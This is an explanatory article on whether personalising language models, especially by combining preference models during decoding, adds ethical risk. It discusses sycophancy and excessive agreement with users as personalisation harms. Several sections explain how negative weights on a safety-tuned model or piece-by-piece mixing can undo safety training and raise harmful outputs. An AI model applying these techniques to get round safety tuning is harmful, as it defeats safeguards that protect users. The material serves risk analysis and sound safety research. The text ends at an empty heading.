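# Ethical risks of personalised language models: what personalisation adds to the risks of the models it is built from

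## What is a personalised language model, and what is claimed about its risks?

A personalised language model is an AI system that writes text adapted to one person or in the voice of a chosen character. Many people already use one. *ChatGPT, Gemini, and Claude quietly get worse over time* (Grush, 2026) describes chatbots that use context from earlier conversations to tailor later ones. Developers call the stored facts memory. *ChatGPT is getting better at remembering everything about you* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that OpenAI began rolling out a new memory system for ChatGPT in June 2026, first to paying users in the United States. Companion apps such as Replika and Character.AI, which let people chat with customised personas, are another example.

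People disagree about whether personalisation creates risks of its own or only passes on those of the underlying models. In November 2025, a group of researchers in Beijing stated in a single sentence that their personalisation method adds no new ethical risk. Judging that claim requires some knowledge of how personalised models are built.

### From base model to preference model

A language model takes a stretch of text and computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. In decoding, the stage at which the trained model produces text, the software picks a token according to those probabilities, appends it, and repeats. This process does not by itself make the text useful. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a raw model, Llama 3.1 405B Base, was given the words "The president of the united states in 2006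 was". It produced the right name, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, executive orders and the Gregorian calendar. Tülu 3 405B, a model that had received further training, answered in two sentences and stopped.

Lambert uses "base model" only for raw models. In work on personalisation, the term means whatever model is being personalised, which is often an assistant that already follows instructions.

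Much of the further training rests on human comparisons. Annotators see a question with two answers and choose the better one. Developers then take a language model, add a small component that outputs a single number, and adjust the whole until chosen answers tend to score above rejected ones. The usual formula, named after Bradley and Terry, turns the scores r of answers A and B into a predicted probability that a person prefers A:

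P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two gives 88%. Training minimises the negative logarithm of this probability over the recorded choices, so the pairs that the model gets confidently wrong add the most to the loss. The predictions depend only on the gap between scores. Adding ten to every score would change no prediction, so a score on its own does not show how good an answer is.

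The result is a reward model, which scores text but does not write it. In the classic method, developers use it to tune a language model. The language model writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes the tokens of the higher-scoring answers more likely. A newer technique, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains the language model directly on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model.

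The scorer and the tuned writer both count as preference models here, because both encode a learned preference. A tuned language model can also score texts. Its score for a text is the density ratio, which is the probability it gives the text divided by the probability the base model gives the same text. A high ratio means that the tuning favoured the text.

Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023), in *Personalisation within bounds*, complain of a "tyranny of the crowdworker", because typically fewer than 100 people supply the comparisons used in training. For one well-known system, five contractors supplied half of them. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, adds that averaging preferences would fail some users even with a perfect sample, which is the basic case for personalising. If 60% of annotators like blunt answers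 and 40% like careful caveats, training on the average produces a blunt model that suits the 40% badly.

### Three routes to a personal answer

Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2024) express personalisation in notation in *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment*. An ordinary model computes p(w_t | w_<t), the probability of the next token given the earlier ones. A personalised model also takes the user, U_i, into account, so it computes p(w_t | w_<t, U_i). Developers can include U_i in several ways.

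For example, a nurse named Ana might ask an assistant what to make for dinner. She works night shifts, eats no meat, cooks for one and dislikes long answers.

The simplest way to personalise a model's answers is to add information about the user to the prompt. Before Ana's question reaches the model, the software adds a few lines from memory: "vegetarian", "one portion", "keep it short". The model itself is the same for everybody. Some systems search a store of personal documents and add only what looks relevant. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the answer can then be no better than the search. Gârbacea sees two further weaknesses: long histories have to be condensed into summaries that lose information, and prompts influence the surface of an answer more readily than the reasoning behind it.

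A developer can also tune the model's parameters, the numbers that training sets. For Ana, the developer would collect her choices between recipes, or her past messages, and train the model on them. This training usually adjusts a small added set of parameters and leaves the rest unchanged. The model then reflects Ana's taste without needing a description of it in the prompt. This method requires enough data about Ana, plus a training run and some storage for each user.

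Composition at decoding time needs neither, if suitable preference models already exist. Suppose one developer has tuned a model towards brevity and another has tuned one towards vegetarian cooking. Ana's assistant gives each model a weight, say 0.6 and 0.4. While the base model drafts an answer, the software checks the draft piece by piece against both preference models and keeps what the weighted combination favours. If Ana starts eating fish, the assistant can change a weight without retraining any of the models.

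In practice the routes overlap. Bu, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Personalized LLM Decoding via Contrasting Personal Preference*, first tune a small set of parameters on one user's data and then steer decoding with a reward signal derived from that tuning. Across five writing tasks, this raised ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap with a reference text, by 10.57% on average. A system described as "decoding-time" may therefore still have used personal data. Even when personalisation happens only during decoding, an assistant that sets Ana's weights for her must have learnt something about her.

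### The claim and its three readings

The disputed sentence comes from *Multi-Personality Generation of LLMs at Decoding-time* by Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), who compose preference models to simulate personality types and to role-play people with a given profile. Their paper ends with a three-sentence impact statement, which assesses the possible harms of the work. They write in the first sentence that the method works entirely at decoding time, composes existing preference models, and requires no new data or retraining. From this they conclude that it introduces no "novel ethical risks beyond those inherent in the base and preference models". They close by recommending responsible use in benign applications, such as personalised assistants and creative simulations.

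The reasons fit the method better than they do the experiments. Chen and colleagues trained the single-trait models themselves by applying DPO to Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They built a personality training set from an existing one and a role-play set with annotations from ChatGPT-4o. The discrepancy is minor, because anyone who has ready-made preference models could skip both the training and the dataset construction.

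A bigger problem is the inference from these reasons to the conclusion. The lack of new data or training rules out new harms only if data and training are the only sources of harm, and Chen and colleagues offer no argument for that premise. Pharmacists check for interactions between approved drugs because a combination can cause harm that neither drug causes alone.

How much they would have to show depends on what "novel ethical risks" means, and the phrase covers at least three things.

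1. **Outputs.** No single answer from the combined system is more harmful than what its parts would write. Ana's dinner suggestion is no worse than the one she would get from the base model or from either preference model alone. Mathematics can settle some of this and tests with harmful requests can settle more.
2. **Abilities.** Nobody can do anything with the combined system that they could not do before.
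3. **Use over time.** No harm grows out of the way people live with the system. Ana might begin with recipes, go on to her sleep and then her marriage, and after a year consult nobody else, though each answer along the way was harmless. Tests of single answers cannot detect this, so the evidence has to come from studies of people.

The claim about abilities is hard to reconcile with low cost, which Chen and colleagues present as the core advantage of their method. The number of models grows in line with the number of traits, not the number of combinations. With ten traits, each on or off, a developer would have to train 1,024 models to cover every combination, whereas composition needs only ten. A swindler who wants a persona with a particular mix of warmth, authority and local manner can get it without a training run. The same swindler could have paid for the training before, so whether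 the claim holds depends on whether making something cheap counts as making it possible. It probably should, because few kinds of misuse were ever impossible for someone with enough money.

The reasons in the impact statement all concern the system's components, which suggests that Chen and colleagues were thinking of outputs. But their conclusion is not limited to outputs, and a company deciding whether to deploy the method would need it to be true in all three senses.

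### Added risk

Each version of the claim is a comparison, so it needs a baseline. Added risk is the harm that a system makes possible or more likely compared with the models it is built from. The term is based on "marginal risk" in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024), which is how much openly released models increase the risk of deliberate misuse beyond closed models or older technology such as web search. Added risk also includes harm that nobody intends.

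A personalised language model can be high-risk even if personalisation adds little risk. If a preference model already produces abuse, a combination that produces just as much adds no risk of abuse. Chen and colleagues allow for this when they set aside the risks inherent in the parts.

Whether a combination of models adds risk also depends on which part it is compared with. Suppose a base model complies with 5% of harmful requests, two preference models built from it comply with 2% and 10%, and their combination complies with 7%. The combination adds risk compared with the base model or the safer preference model, but not compared with the riskier one. If it complied with 15%, it would add risk compared with any of them. Experiments on the other routes to personalisation mostly compare an assistant that has information about the user with the same assistant without it. A rise in flattery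 in these experiments is an added risk of supplying the information. It is evidence of a risk from combining models at decoding time only to the extent that the combined systems would reach users in a similar form.

Researchers often leave the comparison out. Kapoor and colleagues surveyed seven kinds of misuse of open models and found that past studies had not clearly assessed the marginal risk of most of them. Two years later, the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) reports that most evaluations still do not systematically compare models with such baselines.

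### Which harms are in question

The taxonomy that Kirk and colleagues published in 2023 and revised for *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2024 is the natural starting point for listing the risks. They drew it from earlier catalogues of AI harms, research on social media and recommender systems, and studies of training on human feedback. Most of the risks are paired with a benefit, often because the same feature produces both. For example, users may come to depend on a model because it is very useful, or confide in it because it seems to understand them. The table follows the 2024 version.

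| Level | Benefit | Paired risk | How the harm arises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | Efficiency | Effort | Users do unpaid work by giving feedback |
| Individual | Usefulness | Dependency | Users over-rely on the system, and firms profit from their attention |
| Individual | Respect for values | Bias reinforcement | Answers confirm what the user already believes |
| Individual | User autonomy | Essentialism and profiling | The system sorts people by assumed traits without their consent |
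| Individual | Empathy and companionship | Anthropomorphism | Users treat the system as human, disclose secrets or form unhealthy attachments |
| Individual | – | Privacy | The system gathers sensitive information |
| Societal | Inclusion and accessibility | Access disparities | People who cannot afford the technology fall behind |
| Societal | Diversity and representation | Polarisation | Groups drift into echo chambers |
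| Societal | Democratisation and participation | Malicious use | Fraud, disinformation and targeted persuasion get easier |
| Societal | Labour productivity | Labour displacement | Automation removes jobs |
| Societal | – | Environmental harms | Training, storage and use consume more energy |

Kirk and colleagues do not rank the entries by probability or severity, and in the 2023 version they acknowledge a good deal of "informed speculation", since mass-market assistants did not yet personalise. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) still describes systematic evaluation as limited, and introduces a framework for testing three related faults: needless mention of personal details, narrowed answers, and excessive agreement with the user.

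Few of the risks in the table concern a single bad answer. Dependency and anthropomorphism develop with use, malicious use concerns what the system enables different people to do, and profiling and privacy depend on what the system gathers about its user. Even if Chen and colleagues are entirely right about outputs, most of the table would therefore be unaffected. Kirk and colleagues also hold that the risk depends on the technical method of personalisation. Profiling is more likely when a system infers traits from behaviour, whereas explicit ratings do more to reinforce a user's existing selections.

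Their remedy is a set of limits in three tiers. The first covers content the law forbids, such as terrorist material, which the model provider must block for everyone. The second covers any restrictions and requirements that the model provider or the maker of an application chooses to add, such as a rule that answers on contentious topics present several viewpoints. The third leaves the rest, such as tone and length, to users. A lower tier cannot override a higher one, so if the provider blocks advice on bomb-making, no personal setting can restore it. Gârbacea defends a similar "bounded personalization" and thinks it makes the dangers, including manipulation, manageable.

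The scheme assumes a provider with authority over the user. Kirk and colleagues concede that with openly released models, anyone with the skill and computing power could host a personalisable system. Composition at decoding time makes this even easier. A hobbyist can download a base model and a few preference models from different makers and choose how much weight to give each preference model. The hobbyist is then both application provider and end-user, and nobody is in a position to enforce the upper tiers.

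## How are existing preference models combined while text is being written?

Developers can combine preference models during decoding because of how they tune those models. A language model trained only to maximise reward would drift towards odd text that the reward model overrates. The usual methods, including DPO, therefore also penalise the model for moving away from the base model. This penalty creates an exact relationship between reward and probability, which most of the methods below depend on.

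### From reward to density ratio

Write p_base(y) for the probability that the base model gives to a text y as an answer to some prompt, and r(y) for the reward of that text. Tuning searches for the model p that maximises

average of r(y) − β × average of log( p(y) / p_base(y) )

Both averages run over the texts that p would write. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far p has moved from the base model, and β sets the price of moving. Yu, Xing and Xue (2026), in *EXACT*, state the standard solution:

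p_tuned(y) = p_base(y) × e^(r(y)/β) / Z

Z is the sum of p_base(y) × e^(r(y)/β) over all possible texts, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. No other model does better because the objective equals β log Z minus β times the KL divergence between p and p_tuned. The choice of p does not affect the first term, and the divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when p equals p_tuned.

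Suppose the base model finds two answers equally likely and one has a reward one point higher. With β = 1, the tuned model gives the higher-reward answer 73% of the time. With β = 0.1, the value Chen and colleagues used, it gives that answer more than 99.99% of the time.

Nobody can compute Z for a real model, because it sums over every text the model could write. But the formula also works backwards:

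r(y) = β × log( p_tuned(y) / p_base(y) ) + β × log Z

Z is the same for all answers to a given prompt, so it cancels when software compares two of them, leaving the logarithm of the density ratio between the tuned model and the base model. Anyone with both models can therefore recover the preference behind the tuning without seeing the original reward model.

### Adding rewards means multiplying probabilities

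Call the brevity model in Ana's assistant p₁ and the vegetarian model p₂, and suppose that both were tuned from the same base model with the same β. With her weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the overall reward for a text is 0.6 r₁(y) + 0.4 r₂(y). Putting this sum into the formula for a tuned model gives

p_combined(y) ∝ p_base(y) × (p₁(y)/p_base(y))^0.6 × (p₂(y)/p_base(y))^0.4 = p₁(y)^0.6 × p₂(y)^0.4

where ∝ means "equal after rescaling". The base model cancels because the weights sum to one. The result is a product of the two tuned models, and in theory it is exactly the model that a developer would have got by training on Ana's weighted reward from scratch.

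When ratios are multiplied, one very low ratio can make a text less likely even if another model favours it. For example, if the brevity model makes a short recipe for a bacon sandwich four times as likely as the base model does, and the vegetarian model makes it a hundredth as likely, the combined ratio is 4^0.6 × 0.01^0.4, or about 0.36 before rescaling. The recipe therefore becomes less likely than it was under the base model.

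*Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2024) turned this formula into a procedure called multi-objective decoding (MOD). At each step, every tuned model computes its probabilities for the next token. For each candidate token, the software raises each model's probability to the power of that model's weight and multiplies the results, then picks the token with the highest product. All the models must divide text into the same tokens. The formula strictly applies to whole answers, and Shi and colleagues acknowledge that using it token by token may reduce quality somewhat. The formula also assumes that each model was tuned perfectly, but they prove that small tuning errors cause only a limited loss of reward, provided that none of the models has moved far from the base.

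With helpfulness, harmlessness and humour weighted equally, MOD earned 12.8% more reward overall than averaging the models' parameters. In another experiment, MOD combined three ready-made models of different sizes, which specialised in code, safety and general answer quality. With roughly equal weights, the combination scored 55.7 on a set of hard reasoning tasks, compared with 49.4 for the best single model. On a coding test, however, it scored 22.0, below the worst single model's 26.2. Since a combination can do worse on a task than every model in it, it may also be less safe than those models.

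### Checking four tokens at a time

MOD has to run every preference model for every token. Chen and colleagues reduce this computation by having the base model write several tokens ahead. Each preference model can then score those tokens in a single pass through its network, whereas writing them would take one pass per token.

1. The base model writes a chunk of four tokens.
2. Each preference model scores the chunk by its density ratio.
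3. The software multiplies each ratio by its weight and adds the results. If the brevity ratio is 2 and the vegetarian ratio is 1, the score for Ana is 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6.
4. The software accepts the chunk with a probability of score / M, or with certainty if the score is above M. M estimates the highest score likely to occur. After a warm-up, it is 1.2 times the largest of the last 20 scores. If M is 3.2, Ana's chunk has an even chance.
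5. If the chunk fails, the software cuts it back. It tests the first three tokens, then the first two, then the first one, and keeps the longest piece that passes. If nothing passes, the base model draws single tokens until one does.

Step 3 uses a weighted sum where the theory uses a product. Chen and colleagues start from the product, but they drop an exponential, on the grounds that this leaves texts in the same order, and then replace the logarithm of each density ratio with the ratio itself. These changes would preserve the order with one preference model, but may not with two. The bacon recipe has a weighted sum of 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 0.01, or about 2.4, so the algorithm favours a text that the product would suppress. Multiplying the weighted sum by the base model's probability gives 0.6 p₁(y) + 0.4 p₂(y), which is a mixture, so one high ratio is enough for the algorithm to favour a text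 even when the other ratio is very low.

The algorithm also does not sample exactly from this mixture. M is only an estimate, and the beginning of a rejected chunk is not a fresh draw. The base model also proposes only from its most likely tokens, which together hold 90% of the probability. The role-play experiment suggests that these shortcuts matter. If the sampling were exact, the choice of model to propose chunks would make no difference, because the proposer's probability cancels out. Yet when a tuned model proposed the chunks instead of the base model, the average rating from GPT-4o rose from 3.91 to 4.17 out of 5. Any mathematical guarantee about mixtures therefore applies only approximately to the running system.

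### Results and cost

The main experiment used the Myers–Briggs type indicator, a questionnaire that sorts people into 16 types by four either-or traits, such as extraversion or introversion. Chen and colleagues combined their four tuned copies of Llama, one for each trait, to imitate three of the types. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 rated the answers from 1 to 5 for style, thinking, behaviour and naturalness.

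The headline gain in ratings, 16% to 18% over the unmodified Llama model, comes from the version in which a tuned model proposes the chunks. When the base model proposed them, as in the algorithm's description, the gain was 8% to 9%. Describing the personality in the prompt raised ratings by 3% to 4%. Averaging the tuned models' parameters did better than prompting, and the gap between it and the base-model version was under 1% in DeepSeek-R1's ratings and 3% in GPT-4o's.

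Some of the remaining advantage may come from how Chen and colleagues chose the weights. They adjusted them based on accuracy on a multiple-choice question set that was also one of the three test sets. In role-play, where they left the weights equal, their best version and MOD were practically tied. GPT-4o scored them 4.167 and 4.166, and DeepSeek-R1 scored them 4.230 and 4.241.

Speed is a stronger argument for the method. With two preference models, it produced 97 tokens a second, against 120 for the base model alone and 60 for MOD. Checking whole answers instead of chunks produced only 11. The method reportedly needs about 1.4 model passes per token. Two scoring passes for every four tokens would already bring the total to 1.5, so passes that run in parallel are presumably counted as one. With four preference models, the method needed more computation and rejected a larger share of chunks.

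Chen and colleagues had judges rate personality and fluency, but they report no safety test and did not measure how the combined models respond to harmful requests.

### Learning the weights from a user's choices

Few people could state how much weight they put on brevity, so *Drift* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) infers such weights from 50 to 100 choices between pairs of answers. It also replaces tuned preference models with a small language model that is given different instructions. To measure how "emotional" an answer is, the small model computes the answer's probability twice, first under the instruction "You are an AI assistant" and then under "You are an emotional AI assistant". The reward for that attribute is the logarithm of the ratio of the second probability to the first.

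Fitting the weights to a user takes hardly any computation. For each of about 40 attributes, the software adds up the scores of the answers the user chose and subtracts the scores of those the user rejected. The differences, rescaled to a standard length, are the weights. One real user, who used language models only to learn languages, had differences of +1.46 for "concise" and −1.09 for "proverb" before rescaling. Such a list is easy to read, which makes it useful for checking the system but also makes it personal data.

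During decoding, Drift keeps the seven attributes with the largest weights, positive or negative. At every step it shifts the large model's scores for the next token:

new score = large model's score + (1/β) × sum of weight × (small model's score with the attribute − its score without)

With 100 choices per user, judges preferred Drift's answers to those of the unmodified model 61% to 63% of the time. The users were synthetic personas, and GPT-4 made their choices. Yu and colleagues later tested Drift on real people's choices from PRISM, a collection of conversations in which users compared answers. Drift correctly predicted the user's preferred answer 56% to 61% of the time, only one to two percentage points better than pasting the user's history into the prompt. The test was hard for Drift because it supplied about 16 choices per user, far fewer than the method is meant for. On a second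 dataset, which contains ratings of summaries, Drift did slightly better than the pasted history with two base models and five points worse with the third.

Yu and colleagues think the problem is using one set of weights per person. In their data, the same user preferred a neutral account of a quarrel over wedding invitations but a story full of context about an insurance claim. Their method, EXACT, stores a separate profile for each past question. It searches 42 attributes for the three that best explain the user's choice, adding one at a time, which takes about 120 trials instead of the 11,480 needed to test every possible trio. For a new question, it finds the most similar old one and adds that question's three attributes to the prompt. This predicted 66% to 67% of the PRISM choices. Yu and colleagues call EXACT decoding-time personalisation, but it uses the density ratio only to help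 choose words for a prompt and does not combine models.

### Fewer models, or only one

MOD and the method of Chen and colleagues need a tuned model for each trait. *PAD* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), from a different team, uses a single reward model that takes a description of the user's preferences as input. At each step, the reward model scores the base model's ten most likely next tokens, and the software adds these scores to the base model's own. The reward model also worked for preferences it was not trained on, such as "expert" or "creative", and with several base models. GPT-4 preferred PAD's answers to the base model's in 84% of comparisons on one dataset, compared with 78% for answers generated by stating the preferences in the prompt. Generation with PAD took two to three times as long.

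*CLIPer* (Su, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses a much smaller component, a classifier with 160 million parameters. For every possible next token, the classifier estimates how well the text would fit a trait such as "concise", "playful" or "harsh". CLIPer multiplies the base model's probability for that token by this estimate, raised to a power that acts as the trait's weight. For several traits, it multiplies the estimates together, which assumes that the traits are independent. CLIPer's answers won 83% of comparisons with the plain model's answers, but only 53% with those of a model given the preference as an instruction. For traits that users can name, composition may therefore add little to a good prompt.

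Part of the reason may be that the base model can already write what the user wants. In *Rethinking Personalized Generation*, Ma, Zhang and Zhao (2026) generated many answers to each request and picked the one closest to what the user had actually written. The best answer kept getting closer as they generated more, but the answers chosen by general reward models soon stopped improving. So they trained a small ranking network on the generator's internal states. This network can choose among finished answers or steer the generator when the next token is uncertain. On this view, personalisation is mostly selection, which fits the claim that it adds no new kinds of output, though selection can still make a rare output common.

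Two other recent methods keep explicit weights but change what is weighted. *MATO* (2026) starts from objectives written in plain language, such as "explain concepts for a beginner", because building a token-level reward model for every new preference takes a lot of resources. *Common-agency Games for Multi-Objective Test-Time Alignment* (2026) keeps a reward model for each objective and lets the user set their relative importance. *PrefReward* (2026) instead extracts readable tables of stylistic preferences from the user's past texts and uses them to guide decoding.

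### What a weight means

In *Swiss-Knife*, Karmakar, Parvatikar and colleagues (2026) prove that when software adds up raw scores, a model's influence on the ranking is proportional to its weight times the spread of its scores. A weight of 0.6 therefore need not give a model 60% of the influence. If the brevity scores vary four times as much as the vegetarian scores, Ana's weights of 0.6 for brevity and 0.4 for vegetarian food act like a ratio of six to one, and she would get very short recipes, some of them with meat.

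Swiss-Knife puts preference models' scores on a common scale before combining them. It generates seven candidates for the next step of an answer, and three preference models score each one by its log density ratio. It then subtracts each model's average score, divides by the spread and applies the weights. Finally, it compares the candidates in pairs, counting uncertain scores less. Across different weightings of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, it balanced these three goals better than the other five decoding-time methods tested.

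Chen and colleagues add up plain ratios, which can differ far more widely than their logarithms. Their weights are also hard to interpret. Their definition of the problem requires weights that are at least zero and sum to one, but the best weights they found for the personality type INFJ were 1 for extraversion, 0 for sensing, −9 for thinking and −3 for judging. Taken literally, these weights reward extraversion and penalise judging, although INFJ is an introverted and judging type. The software rejects any chunk whose total is negative, so a chunk can pass only if its extraversion ratio is at least nine times its thinking ratio plus three times its judging ratio.

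Negative weights have ordinary uses, such as steering text away from proverbs in Drift. But giving a safety-tuned model a negative weight can make answers more harmful, without anyone having to train a harmful model. MOD allows negative weights as long as all the weights sum to one. When Shi and colleagues changed the weight of a safety-tuned model in MOD from 0 to −4, the harmlessness score of the answers fell from −8.3 to −14.9, while helpfulness stayed about the same.

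| Method | What it needs from the user | What it combines | May weights be negative? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MOD, by Shi and colleagues | A weight for each objective | Next-token probabilities of separately tuned models | Yes, if all weights sum to one |
| Chunk checking, by Chen and colleagues | A weight for each trait, or a target personality for which the developer finds weights | Density ratios of separately tuned models | Not in the definition, but yes in the experiments |
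| Drift, by Kim and colleagues | 50 to 100 choices between answers | A large model's token scores with those of a small model under different instructions | Yes |
| PAD, by Chen, Zhang and colleagues | A description of preferences | A base model with one personalised reward model | No limit stated |
| EXACT, by Yu and colleagues | Past choices between answers | No models; it adds three attributes to the prompt | It has no weights |
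| CLIPer, by Su and colleagues | A selection from six traits | A base model with one small classifier | Experiments used only positive ones |
| Swiss-Knife, by Karmakar and colleagues | A weight for each objective | Rescaled log density ratios of tuned models | No |
| Ranking network, by Ma and colleagues | Past texts or a profile | A base model with one small ranking network | It has no user weights |
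| *MATO* | Objectives in plain language, with weights | Rewards for the stated objectives | No |
| *Common-agency Games for Multi-Objective Test-Time Alignment* | A weight for each objective | A base model with several reward models | No |

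## Can the combination do harm that none of its parts would do?

For one way of combining models, the answer is provably no. In a true mixture, software picks one preference model at random for each answer, with the weights as the odds, and that model writes the whole answer. Let H be any set of harmful texts, p_i(H) the probability that model i answers a given prompt with one of them, and w_i the model's weight. If no weight is negative and the weights sum to one, then

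p_mix(H) = w₁ × p₁(H) + … + w_n × p_n(H)

p_mix(H) ≤ (w₁ + … + w_n) × largest p_i(H) = largest p_i(H)

An average cannot exceed the largest number in it. The proof works for every set H, so it does not depend on a particular definition of harm. Chen and colleagues are therefore right about the outputs of this kind of system.

The result would also save developers a lot of testing. A mixture's rate of harm is the weighted average of its parts' rates, so a developer who has tested ten preference models separately can calculate the rate for any mixture of them.

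The guarantee limits risk only relative to the riskiest part, and it depends on the weights staying the same from one question to the next. Suppose model 1 answers 10% of harmful medical requests and no harmful financial ones, while model 2 does the reverse. If half the harmful requests are medical and half are financial, each model answers 5% of them. An assistant that uses model 1 for medicine and model 2 for finance answers 10%.

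### Multiplying probabilities

The exact solution to the training problem is a product, and products have no such guarantee. Suppose Ana's assistant can give three answers: A is a two-line bacon recipe, B is a long lentil recipe, and H is advice to skip dinner and live on coffee. With equal weights, the numbers are as follows.

| Answer | Brevity model | Vegetarian model | Mixture | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
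| A: short bacon recipe | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.455 | 0.34 |
| B: long lentil recipe | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.455 | 0.34 |
| H: skip dinner, drink coffee | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.32 |

The last column is calculated by multiplying the two models' probabilities for each answer, taking the square root, and dividing by the total. The square roots are 0.095 for A, 0.095 for B and 0.09 for H, which add up to 0.28, so the probability of H is 0.09 / 0.28, or about 0.32. Each model alone gives the harmful advice 9% of the time, but the combined model gives it about 32% of the time. The advice is short and contains no meat, so it is the only answer that neither model makes very unlikely.

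In general, Hölder's inequality gives

p_product(H) ≤ p₁(H)^w₁ × … × p_n(H)^w_n / Z

The numerator is the weighted geometric mean of the parts' probabilities of harm. Z is the sum of p₁(y)^w₁ × … × p_n(y)^w_n over all texts y, and it measures how much the models overlap. It equals one if they are identical and approaches zero as they diverge. In Ana's case Z is 0.28, and the probability of harm equals the bound.

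In *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025) prove a similar bound for a rule that uses the median of the models' probabilities. This bound also divides the parts' risk by their overlap. They warn that the overlap between language models may shrink exponentially with the length of the text. If each token multiplied Z by 0.98, Z would be about 0.018 after 200 tokens, and the bound would allow a 57-fold increase in harm, though it would not imply that harm increases at all.

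MOD, the method of Shi and colleagues, always takes the token with the highest product, so a small change in the models' probabilities can cause a large change in the output. If A, B and H are single tokens with the numbers above, H narrowly loses, at 0.09 against 0.095. If each model shifted one percentage point from its most likely token to H, H would win by 0.100 to 0.094 and MOD would choose it every time. Neither model would ever choose H on its own if decoded in the same way.

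Products can also suppress harm. If the vegetarian model gave H a probability of only 0.01% and moved the rest to B, the product would give H 1.5% of the time and the mixture 4.5%. Shi and colleagues' measurements of toxic text fit this pattern. Their three ready-made models produced it at rates of 5%, 0% and 1.1%. A combination that gave the most toxic model a weight of 0.75 produced it at a rate of 0.58%, compared with a weighted average of 3.9% for the three models.

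So one safe part can partly block harm from the others, and the danger lies in weaknesses that all the parts share. Preference models tuned from the same base are likely to share some. Even separately developed models share some weaknesses. Kalai and colleagues point out that some ways of getting round safety training work on many models, whoever trained them.

### Mixing piece by piece

Chen and colleagues turn the product into a weighted sum in two steps, and both are errors. Dropping the exponential keeps texts in the same order, but the chance of accepting a draft must also be proportional to the ratio of its target probability to its probability under the base model. Suppose the target makes one text 100 times as likely as the base model does, and another 10 times. The natural logarithms of these ratios are 4.6 and 2.3, so a sampler that used logarithms would be twice as likely to accept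 the first text as the second, when it should be ten times as likely.

The second step replaces the logarithm of a density ratio with the ratio itself, but these are not proportional either. This second error exactly cancels the first when there is only one preference model. With several, it leaves an arithmetic average of the ratios instead of the geometric average in the exact solution.

The errors make the method safer in theory, but may not in practice. The arithmetic average corresponds to a mixture, but the guarantee for mixtures applies to whole texts, and the algorithm mixes four tokens at a time.

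Suppose a harmful text has two halves. Model 1 writes the first half 90% of the time but then continues with the second half only 1% of the time. Model 2 writes the first half only 1% of the time but, given the first half, continues with the second 90% of the time. Each model produces the full text 0.9% of the time (0.9 × 0.01), and so does a true mixture, which picks one model at random to write the whole text. If software instead averages the two models' probabilities at each half, the full text appears 20.7% of the time (0.455 × 0.455). With four pieces alternating in the same way, averaging makes the text 529 times as likely as either model does.

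Real models could differ in this way. *When Skills Meet Safety* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that safety training mainly affects the first few tokens of an answer. So a model that almost never begins a harmful answer may still continue one that another model has begun.

A true mixture avoids the problem because the text so far is evidence about which model is writing. After the first half, the odds are 90 to 1 that it came from model 1, which rarely writes the second half. Software could reproduce this with little extra computation by updating the weights after each chunk, since it already computes the necessary probabilities, but Chen and colleagues keep the weights fixed.

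Products of probabilities change in a similar way when software multiplies them token by token instead of over whole texts, as Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) show in *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo*. They gave GPT-2, an early language model, the openings "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is", and multiplied the probabilities under the two prompts to find people who are both physicists and authors. Multiplying token by token put too much probability on "a great guy" and too little on "Carl Sagan", because a word like "a" is a likely next token after either opening. As a check, they scored the same completions under a prompt that asked for a physicist and author. Those scores correlated at 0.96 with the whole-text product and only 0.09 with the token-by-token product.

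Chan and colleagues propose keeping many partial texts at once and reweighting them during generation, which gets closer to the whole-text rule as the number of partial texts grows. They also found that multiplying probabilities consistently gave better results than averaging them. Developers who care about quality may therefore choose multiplication, even though its guarantee is weaker.

### Negative weights

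Both bounds assume that no weight is negative. Suppose an ordinary model answers a prompt harmfully 5% of the time, and a safety-tuned model 1% of the time. With weights of 5 and −4, which sum to one, the weighted sum gives a harmful answer 5 × 5% − 4 × 1% = 21% of the time, and the product gives one 97% of the time.

Shi and colleagues tested these weights, among others, in the experiment where a negative weight on a safety-tuned model made answers more harmful. More than half of the drop in the harmlessness score came with the first step, from a weight of 0 to −1. Their explanation is that a model tuned towards safety has also learnt what to avoid, and a negative weight reverses that knowledge. When they instead averaged the models' parameters, with weights of 5 and −4, the resulting model just repeated a single word.

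Chen and colleagues used negative weights for a harmless purpose, to suppress personality traits that clash with the target. But the weights they settled on for the type INFJ were 1, 0, −9 and −3. If all the preference models give a chunk the same probability as the base model does, every density ratio is 1, the chunk scores 1 − 9 − 3 = −11, and the algorithm rejects it. A refusal to help with a dangerous request could easily be such a chunk, because tuning a model for personality is unlikely to change how it refuses.

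The product bound does not cover Drift, Kim and colleagues' method, even when all of a user's weights are positive, because Drift's formula gives the small model without the added instruction a negative exponent.

| Rule | Upper limit on the probability of harm | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture of whole texts | The riskiest part's probability | None of the personalisation methods discussed here |
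| Product over whole texts | Geometric mean of the parts' probabilities, divided by their overlap | The exact solution, which MOD approximates token by token |
| Mixture piece by piece, with fixed weights | The riskiest part's probability for each piece, but not for the whole text | Roughly, the algorithm of Chen and colleagues with positive weights |
| Sum or product with negative weights | Neither of the first two limits holds | The INFJ experiment, the safety experiment of Shi and colleagues, and Drift |

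### A rule with a guarantee

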